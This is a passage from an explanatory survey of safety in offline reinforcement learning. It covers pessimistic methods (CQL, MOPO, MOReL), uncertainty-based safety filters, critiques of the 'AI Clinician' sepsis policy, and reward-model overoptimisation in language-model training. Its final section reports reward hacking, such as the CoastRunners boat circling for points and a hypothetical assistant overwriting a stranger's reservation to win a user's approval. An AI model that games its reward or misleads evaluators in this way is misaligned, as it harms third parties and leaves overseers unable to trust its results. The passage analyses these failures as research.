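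Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, CQL's estimate of the average value of the policy's actions is no higher than the true average. Its estimate for a single common action may still be too high, as the 10.05 here would be if a is really worth 10. The proof covers value tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. In Kumar and colleagues' hopper tests, using the lowest estimate from several networks overestimated the return by thousands to trillions, while CQL underestimated it by 7 to 43.

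### Benchmark results, then and now

Kidambi and colleagues set the three methods side by side on D4RL, taking the MOPO and CQL scores from those methods' own papers. The "no safeguard" column shows soft actor-critic, a standard online method, trained on the stored data:

| Dataset | No safeguard | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 11.3 | 11.7 | 53.6 | 10.8 |
| Hopper, mixed | 3.5 | 67.5 | 93.6 | 48.6 |
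| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.6 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.0 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | −2.4 | 53.1 | 40.2 | 46.2 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 4.1 | 36.6 | 64.4 | 54.9 |

All three did far better on average than the method with no safeguard, but none was best in every test. On the medium-expert hopper data, Yu and colleagues got 56.0 from their method without the penalty, with wide variation between runs, and 111.9 from imitating the recorded actions. When the data contain plenty of expert behaviour, imitation can do as well as more complex methods. CQL's advantage was clearer on harder tasks. In the largest ant mazes, where an agent must combine parts of different recorded runs into a route, CQL scored about 15, while imitation and the other methods in that comparison scored 0.

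These figures are now out of date. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, December 2025) reported the best results yet on seven datasets from D4RL and a newer benchmark, NeoRL. Its method, NEUBAY, does not use pessimism but was competitive with the leading methods that do.

The scores measure reward, so a fall lowers them only by the reward the robot loses. A robot that scores 100 on average may still fall occasionally, and on a real machine those falls could matter more than the average score.

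### The guarantee for pessimistic agents

Jin and colleagues worked out how much a pessimistic agent can lose. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates the value of every action from the data, subtracts an uncertainty term Γ, limits the result to the range of possible returns, and picks the action with the highest score. It then uses those scores in its estimates for the step before.

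Suppose that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, Γ is at least as large as the error in every estimate. Then, with the same probability, the agent's loss compared with the best possible policy satisfies

loss ≤ 2 · Σ E*[ Γ(s, a) ]

The sum runs over the steps of the task, and E* is an average over the states and actions that the best policy would visit, so only uncertainty about those states and actions adds to the sum. The data can contain almost no information about the thousands of bad actions elsewhere, because the penalty keeps the agent from being misled by them.

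In the example with a and b, the loss is at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 if a is really best, and at most 2 × 5 = 10 if b is. The theorem holds in both cases, but the bound is loose when the data barely cover the best choice. For a class of problems with a linear structure, Jin and colleagues show that when the data cover the best policy's path well, the bound on the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs, so four times as many runs halve it. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case for this class.

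Earlier theory had usually required the data to cover all states and actions, or all the policies an agent might consider. This theorem requires only that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act, and that Γ bound the errors. The first condition fails if the environment changes, as when the bridge moves in the lava world. The second is hard to meet with neural networks, because nobody has a dependable Γ for them.

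The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best policy, so it doesn't establish that that policy, or the agent's imitation of it, is safe enough. Like the robust Bellman equation, it assumes the rewards are correct and doesn't account for errors in learned rewards.

### Averaging over plausible models

Ni and colleagues question whether an offline agent needs pessimism. They take a Bayesian approach, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them on evidence. They keep a range of world models that all fit the data, weight each by how plausible it is, and train an agent to get the highest average return across them.

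Averaging can also stop an agent from overvaluing an action because of a lucky sample. Suppose the agent expects, before seeing any data, that actions are worth about 8, give or take 2, and treats a single sample as accurate to within 5. After seeing the data, it values a at about 9.9 and b at only 8.6, so it chooses a even without a penalty. With a much vaguer prior of 8, give or take 10, it values a at 10.0 and b at 11.2, so it chooses b. The protection therefore depends on sensible prior beliefs, much as MOPO's depends on a sensible λ.

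There is a good case for averaging when the data are poor, because a pessimistic agent favours whatever behaviour is most common in the records, and may stick to it even when it is bad. Ni and colleagues illustrate this in a simple problem with no sequence of states, where the Bayesian agent did well on low-quality data and the pessimistic one failed.

In the robot tasks, the researchers found that dropping pessimism worked only with long rollouts, in some cases of several hundred steps. One reason is that inflated value estimates do much less damage in long rollouts. If an imagined run stops after 5 steps and a value network estimates the remaining reward, that estimate counts for 95% of its full weight at a discount factor of 0.99. After 300 steps, it counts for 5%. But longer rollouts also give the model's own errors more time to build up, so the researchers had to design the method to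 contain them.

For safety, the bigger difference may be that replacing pessimism with averaging can bring exploration back after training, when the agent starts to act in the world. NEUBAY's agent takes its history into account, so it can work out during use which of the plausible models is right and adapt. An agent that maximises its average return in this way has a reason to try b early if it can go back to a afterwards, just as it was worth trying setting C on the machine. If b is a trap that the range of models omits or gives too little weight, the agent may fall into it.

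### Does uncertainty track danger?

MOPO and MOReL train a policy to avoid situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. This makes sense as a way to stop the policy from exploiting the model's errors, but it is less clear that avoiding uncertainty will also keep a robot from hitting things.

*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) tests this with a planner that simulates possible routes in a learned model and steers using lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Adding a penalty for model uncertainty raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The correlation between uncertainty and risk was below 0.15. Uncertainty was high in open space, while the danger was near walls. The penalty therefore pushed the planner into narrow corridors, where its predictions were more certain but it had less room for error.

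A robot can be quite certain that it is about to hit a wall, so penalizing uncertainty is no substitute for penalizing collisions. *Learning from World Feedback* replaced the uncertainty penalty with signals tied to collisions: the smallest lidar distance, the time left before impact, and a predictor trained on past collisions. These cut the collision rate to between 1% and 14% with the same world model and planner. The predictor needs data from past collisions, so Cohen and Hutter's objection to robust methods applies here too. The result comes from one kind of environment, and uncertainty may still be useful in others, but it shows that designers should check whether uncertainty predicts accidents before relying on it.

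Uncertainty can also fail at its original purpose of catching the model's errors. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, an agent that learns from camera images. Such a model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. They trained it on four simulated tasks, including the hopper and the walker, and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five networks. They then ran imagined rollouts of 50 steps and replayed the same actions in the simulator to see where the body actually went.

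When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the real ones. The predicted run had drifted back to familiar situations, regardless of what the real robot would have done. Rollouts from familiar states also built up errors while disagreement stayed low. The penalty in MOPO and the cut-off in MOReL would have had little effect in either case, because disagreement was low while the errors grew. The model also overestimated reward on average, probably because the robot was doing well in most of the familiar situations.

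Berger and colleagues contrast this with models that predict joint positions and speeds directly, such as those in MOPO and MOReL. In those models, a rollout from an unfamiliar state tends to become unstable, and disagreement rises with the error. The 2020 results therefore still hold for the models that produced them, but they may not carry over to robots that learn from cameras. The researchers measured the gap between uncertainty and error, but they say the drift towards familiar states is so far mainly something they have seen in plots.

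They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem, and that the latent model itself has to change. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) moves in that direction by building a measure of doubt into each predicted step. The doubt accumulates along the rollout, so returning to familiar-looking states does not erase it. The agent gives less weight to imagined experience with more accumulated doubt. In tests on four kinds of world model, this measure detected drifting rollouts that seventeen other uncertainty measures mostly missed, and agents that used it learned faster and made safer choices.

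### Stopping a robot before it reaches the unfamiliar

Uncertainty can still be useful as one of several warning signs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that monitors any policy, or a person operating a robot by remote control. In one example, a simulated car's training data contained no case of it driving into a certain obstacle. In the world model's prediction of such a collision, the car jumped to a safe place on the other side, so a filter that relied on the model would have let it drive on.

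The method, called UNISafe, measures how much a group of networks disagree about each move from one latent state to the next. It doesn't rely on the predicted state alone because that state may look familiar, as the car's did. It sets an alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses data held back from training. With 1,000 familiar moves and an accepted false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be at about the 950th lowest disagreement.

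The filter counts a state as a failure if a classifier recognises a known hazard, such as a toppled block, or if disagreement is above the threshold. It allows a proposed action if it computes that the robot could still avoid every failure afterwards. Otherwise, it substitutes the safest action it can find. In one test, a person used the filter while guiding a robot arm through Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without knocking it over. The training data contains few of the ways a tower can fall.

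The statistical guarantee covers only familiar moves, at least 95% of which will pass the filter in the example above. It doesn't cover how many dangerous moves the filter will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of failures that have never happened. A filter with a high threshold could satisfy the guarantee and still miss most dangerous moves.

UNISafe avoids some of the problems in the other studies. It has a separate signal for known hazards, so it doesn't rely on uncertainty to detect a wall. It also scores an imagined run by its worst moment, so an early spike in disagreement still counts after the run drifts back to familiar states. The robot takes a new camera image at every step, which Berger and colleagues found keeps the latent state much closer to reality. The filter is still vulnerable when errors build up without a spike in disagreement, as they did in rollouts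 from familiar states.

Pessimism and filters both keep a robot close to what its data cover, which is a handicap when it has to work somewhere new. Cao and colleagues therefore let an agent continue learning after offline training. They keep the offline policy, add a new one, and choose randomly between the actions the two propose, favouring the one with the higher estimated value. On simulated tasks with camera input, this produced almost no safety violations, and a real robot arm adapted to new danger zones after a few trials. But those trials are exploration, and the offline policy can make them safer only to the extent that its data apply to the new place.

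## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they differ widely in how much of each they give and when. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy for these decisions, called the "AI Clinician".

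The AI Clinician learned offline, like the simulated robots in the previous section, so the risk was that doctors might later follow a policy based on an incorrect model of patients.

### Turning patients into states and doses

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues used up to 72 hours of data from each of 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis, starting a day before the estimated onset and ending two days after. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar values into 750 states. Two more states represented survival and death.

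Five levels of each drug gave the agent 25 possible treatments:

| Level | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Fluid (ml per four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | up to 0.08 | up to 50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

The reward was +100 at the end of the stay if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers counted how often each treatment had led from each state to every other, used those frequencies as the model, and computed the policy with the highest expected return. As a precaution, they excluded from each state any treatment that doctors had given fewer than five times in that state.

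They repeated this 500 times with different random samples of the records and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, where it scored 84.5 and the doctors' actual treatment scored 56.9. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given, recommending vasopressors 30% of the time compared with the doctors' 17%.

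*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough conversion from such scores to death rates. A score is about γᵀ × (100 − 200m), where m is the death rate and T is the number of steps in a stay. With T = 14, the doctors' score corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in those hospitals, and the policy's score corresponds to less than 2%. Even if the stays were so short that discounting hardly mattered, the policy's score would correspond to about 8%. Either rate would be a very large improvement, but no patient had yet been treated under the policy.

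### Estimating the value of an untried policy

The score came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from records that another policy produced. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients who happened to receive the treatments that the new policy would have chosen:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the treatment given ÷ doctors' probability of it)

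estimated value = average over patients of (weight × return)

Suppose that at each of two steps, doctors give a low dose 80% of the time and a high dose 20% of the time, while a new policy would give the high dose 90% of the time. Each low dose multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125, and each high dose multiplies it by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. For 100 patients the result might be:

| Doses received | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient | Total weight |
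|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 64 | 48 | 0.016 | 1 |
| One of each | 32 | 24 | 0.56 | 18 |
| High, high | 4 | 4 | 20.25 | 81 |

With the same rewards of +100 and −100 and no discounting, the new policy scores 90.5 and the doctors score 52. But four patients account for 81% of the weight. If one of them had died, the new policy and the doctors would both have scored 50. If every patient has a 75% chance of survival whatever the dose, all four will survive about 32% of the time, so the new policy could easily look far better than the doctors by luck.

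Longer stays make this worse, because a policy that agrees with doctors on 70% of steps agrees on all 13 steps of a stay only about 1% of the time. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from the same database as the AI Clinician, in much the same way. On average, only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatments it recommended. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 overall, so they were also unusual. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

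Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted version of the method, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. They also assumed that the policy would follow its own recommendation only 99% of the time, so that no patient's weight fell to zero, but weights can still become very small. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 24 other treatments, each time a patient received a treatment that the policy didn't recommend and that doctors chose 30% of the time, the patient's weight is multiplied by about 0.001.

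Testing the policy at other hospitals guards against a lucky choice among the 500 candidates, but it doesn't remove a bias that both sets of records share. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out that a policy of never giving either drug outscored the doctors in most of the 500 trials, which is a sign of such a bias. The policy probably scored well because the patients whose treatment matched it were those who never needed the drugs.

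In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy but denied that it applied to their own policy, which gives more vasopressor than doctors do. The higher dosing shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold treatment, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical.

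As a second kind of evidence, the 2018 paper reported that patients whose doses came closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern with a random policy and with a policy of never treating anyone. Most dose levels are tiny compared with the largest, so nearly any policy recommends doses close to zero on that scale. The patients whose doses were furthest from the recommendation are therefore those who received the most drugs, and they are usually the sickest.

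### When treatment looks dangerous

More records would reduce the role of luck, but they would not correct for confounding, which occurs when something missing from the model affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate in two groups of patients, and doctors give it mostly to the sicker group:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
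| Sicker | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less sick | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both groups | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

If the model puts both groups in one state, the agent learns to withhold the drug. Importance weighting uses the same states, so it predicts a death rate of 18% without the drug, compared with 25.5% under the doctors. Withholding the drug from everyone would actually raise the death rate to 30%. The estimate already uses half of the patients, and a million more records of the same kind would not correct it.

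Gottesman and colleagues saw something like this in practice, when their agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Few records showed such patients going without treatment, and those who were treated often died, so the rarely tried option looked better. The learned policy also depended on how the clustering defined the states. When the researchers reran the clustering with 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments.

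Komorowski and two other creators of the AI Clinician co-wrote that paper. They also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which concludes that learning from records is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

### What the policies recommended

Jeter and colleagues tried to rebuild the AI Clinician from its published description, using one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Their version also had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, but in one patient's chart it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was often below the recommended minimum. They attributed this partly to the evaluation method, which gives almost no weight to patients whom the policy would have treated differently, and partly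 to the lack of any reward for keeping blood pressure up.

They also objected to the original four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The record may then show a normal average pressure alongside the drug, so an agent could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

Komorowski and colleagues replied, fairly, that a different model trained on a fraction of the patients could not show what theirs would do, and that a single chart proved little. They also defended rewarding their model only for survival, since trials had found that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure can worsen survival. But they called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and conceded that it might have learned some wrong decisions.

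*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) found some recommendations that were probably wrong. Its evidence is harder to dismiss because it used the AI Clinician's published code and the same database. In one state, where most measurements were near normal, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor. One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and restarting the drugs would probably have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs.

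The recommendation came from very little data. Of the 161 patients in that state who had received the common treatment, 148 survived. Only six had received the recommended treatment, one more than the minimum of five, and all six survived. If the true survival rate were 92% under both treatments, all six would survive about 60% of the time. A pessimistic agent would have compared low estimates of survival, roughly 88% for the common treatment and 61% for the recommended one, and chosen the common treatment.

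Komorowski and colleagues stressed that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients received the recommended treatment. But in the 100 states where doctors followed the policy least often, Ji and colleagues found an average of only 6.4 examples of the recommended treatment per state. In 99 of these states, the most common treatment included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87. These 100 states made up about a quarter of the training data.

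The model also simulated discharges that were unrealistically early. Among the simulated stays that ended in survival, 53% ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 5% of the recorded ones. Ji and colleagues traced part of this to how Komorowski and colleagues had handled long stays, cutting them off after 20 steps and recording the patient's eventual outcome as if it came next. The model therefore learned that a critically ill patient might be discharged at any moment. Komorowski and colleagues had reported that simulated and real stays had similar average lengths, about 14 steps, but the distributions of those lengths differed greatly.

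All this is misdirected exploitation, because the policy would recommend 848 ml of fluid even if nobody could learn anything from the result. Forbidding exploration shifted the risk to the model, where a high score could hide it.

### Medical dead-ends

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, trained an agent to find treatments to avoid, which requires less evidence from the records than finding the best treatment. An agent can warn against a treatment using evidence about that treatment alone, but to recommend the best one it must compare it with all the others, including those that doctors rarely gave.

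"Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments" defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, which makes it a kind of trap. Under the paper's rule, if a treatment leads to a dead-end or to immediate death with probability at least λ, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, the policy may choose a treatment with an 80% risk at most 20% of the time.

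Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the agent learns a substitute. It receives a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best achievable value of a treatment, Q_D, is then minus the lowest possible probability of death after it, assuming the best care from then on. Fatemi and colleagues proved that a policy obeys the rule if

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

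where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing treatment a in state s. Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the patient with a 10% chance of dying under the best later care. Its Q_D is −(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = −0.37, so its cap is 63%. In an actual dead-end every cap is zero, and no policy can meet them all because its probabilities must add up to 1. There the method can only raise an alarm.

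The idea first appeared as a way to make exploration safer for agents that learn by trial and error. Fatemi and colleagues adapted it to stored records of 19,611 sepsis patients, again from MIMIC-III, and used the same grid of 25 treatments. They trained one neural network to estimate Q_D and a second, with a reward of +1 for recovery, to check the first. On patients held back from training, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Red flags lasting more than eight hours occurred in 0.5% of survivors and 32.6% of those who died.

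Even a low false positive rate can make a substantial share of the flags false, because survivors outnumbered the dead by more than nine to one. If those rates held for all 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors in the test group, about 16 flags would be false and 34 correct, so roughly a third would be false. The method would also miss most of the patients who later died, although some of them may have had no dangerous treatment to flag.

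A red flag doesn't prove that a patient has reached a dead-end either. In theory Q_D is −1 at a dead-end, but Fatemi and colleagues set the red-flag threshold at −0.25 to allow for errors in the networks. They warn that networks of this kind tend to overestimate values, which makes the method miss dangers more often than it raises false alarms. Confounding also remains a problem, even though the method learns only which treatments to avoid. If doctors give the largest doses to patients who are already dying, the method may wrongly attribute the deaths to the doses. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the method at another hospital or asked doctors to review its warnings, and they intended it to inform doctors' decisions, not to replace them.

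### Later studies and the missing trial

Researchers have since applied the AI Clinician and similar policies in new settings. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the AI Clinician could work with data from emergency departments, where clinicians make many of the crucial early decisions. A policy trained on intensive-care patients faces distribution shift there.

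Other researchers have studied narrower decisions. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reviews a study of a policy that decides only when to add another vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already on norepinephrine. Across several sets of records, the policy generally recommended starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose was 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. Because it has so few options, this policy should agree with doctors more often than one that chooses among 25 treatments, so more patients' records would be available to evaluate it.

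Shorter steps might answer Jeter's objection about blood pressure, but they worsen the problem of small samples. A policy that agrees with doctors on 90% of steps agrees throughout a stay of 13 four-hour steps about 25% of the time. If the same stay is divided into one-hour steps and the rate of agreement per step is unchanged, the figure is 0.4%. Sun and Tang (2026) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, and they report that most studies still use four.

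Hospital records may contain too little information about the effects of treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports that doctors often find learned recommendations spurious, and suggests that the recorded treatments vary too little to learn from. In its preliminary tests, knowing which treatment a patient had received did not significantly improve predictions of how severe the illness would become.

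Some experiments have tested the advice on doctors instead of patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used the AI Clinician's suggested doses in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had experts rate the possible treatments, then compared how often critical-care doctors chose the best one with how often the advice matched it. Such experiments can show whether doctors would catch a bad recommendation, but they can't show whether following good recommendations saves lives.

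That would take a prospective trial, which follows patients after some of their doctors begin using the policy. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the AI Clinician needed prospective testing, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published such a trial. A trial would bring back the exploration that training on records had avoided, but doctors could overrule the policy, and researchers could stop the trial early if patients did worse.

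## Language models trained against a learned reward

The AI Clinician's reward was reasonable, since survival is most of what a patient with sepsis wants, but its model of how patients respond to drugs was poor. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, the reward is usually the weaker part.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for making progress round it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. This is misdirected exploitation and, as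 with the faulty meter on the machine with three settings, more experience would not have corrected it.

The researchers thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this. Language models get a lot of human feedback, but mostly indirectly, from a network trained to predict it.

### Fitting a reward to human choices

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers start with a language model that already imitates good answers, have it write two answers to the same prompt, and ask a person to choose. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer y a score r(y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the person's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

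P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. If the scores are 2 and 1, choosing the first answer adds 0.31 to the total and choosing the second adds 1.31, so training on the second choice moves the scores closer together.

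The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is now the policy, and the reward model serves as its estimate of what people want.

That picture can be wrong because people approve of things they would reject if they knew more. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives a hypothetical example in a talk (Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*). A user asks an assistant for a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant replaces the name on somebody else's reservation with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Dragan also describes an experiment in which training on human feedback made a policy look better to its evaluators while it got worse at the task.

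Even well-informed choices can mislead, because people often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that the usual training method can assign reward to the vegetables themselves in both cases, and that a small mistake of this kind can lead to very poor behavior. In the paper's example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant state to reach a goal, then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 20, the unpleasant state is worth −1, and the wait lasts 100 steps with a reward of 0. Completing the rounds earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives the unpleasant state +1, because people were glad to see the agent on its way to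 the goal. Under the learned reward, staying in that state forever earns 1 a step, while completing the rounds earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 a step, the worst possible.

### Better, then worse

As training increases the learned reward, the real quality of the answers usually rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The broader term reward hacking covers any strategy that scores well without doing what the designers intended, such as a boat-racing agent circling in a lagoon to collect points instead of finishing the race.

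Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would need a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

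They plotted the gold score against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Their measure of distance was based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which robust planners use to bound transition probabilities. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] over answers y written by π

The divergence is calculated with the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is 0. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave once in 1,000 times, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Gao and colleagues used the divergence's square root, d, as the distance between the policies.

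They optimised in two ways. In "best-of-n" sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. This gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed a different curve for each, with constants α and β that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak. The example values below use made-up constants, α = 1 for both methods, β = 0.2 for best-of-n and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning:

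| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance where the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |
| Example: peak | d = 2.5, KL = 6.25, score 1.25 | d = 4.5, KL = 20, score 1.8 |
| Example: gain gone | d = 5, KL = 25 | d = 12.2, KL = 148 |

In the best-of-n example, the gain peaks at about 1,400 answers and would disappear entirely at about 200 billion. Nobody will generate that many, so the computation required limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

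The curves are only fits to data, but Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher score but peaked at almost the same distance.

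Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, and never drops. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons used to train the proxy, so it keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

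The experiment leaves out the error that arises when people's labels don't match what they want, because its gold model was correct by definition. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to their results, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

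Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true rewards. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the second term in the braces is 8.7, so permitting more than about 8.7 nats cannot raise the limit on the gain and risks overoptimisation. Three million comparisons would raise the figure only to 11 nats and the largest possible gain by 12%. A curve of this shape, with the gain growing as the square root of log M, fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well. Collecting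 more comparisons of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make optimisation safer.

### Penalties and limits on distance

The standard defence is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one it started from. It then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is now the price of divergence, not the constant in Gao's curves. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive by treating π₀ as a prior belief and the reward as evidence:

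π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 99.9% of the time and an odd one 0.1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores them 1 and 5. The trained policy then gives the odd answer about 5% of the time with β = 1 and about 75% of the time with β = 0.5. If the reference policy gave the odd answer only once in a billion times, it would stay rare at both settings. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training at any positive β.

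In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a policy from moving past the point where its gold score is highest, but can't raise that highest score.

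A developer can also set a constraint, a fixed limit on the total divergence. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) switched to a constraint in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* after they had trouble tuning a penalty. When their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty did not stop the agent from using it, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing.

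The effect of the limit also depends on how it measures distance from the reference policy. Total variation measures how much probability has moved from some answers to others. If it were limited to 10 percentage points, the agent could move all 10 to an answer that the reference policy never gives. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward gain probability, even if the reference policy is perfect. A limit on KL divergence prevents the agent from giving answers that the reference policy never gives, because any chance of such an answer would make the divergence infinite.

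### Pessimistic scores and fresh labels

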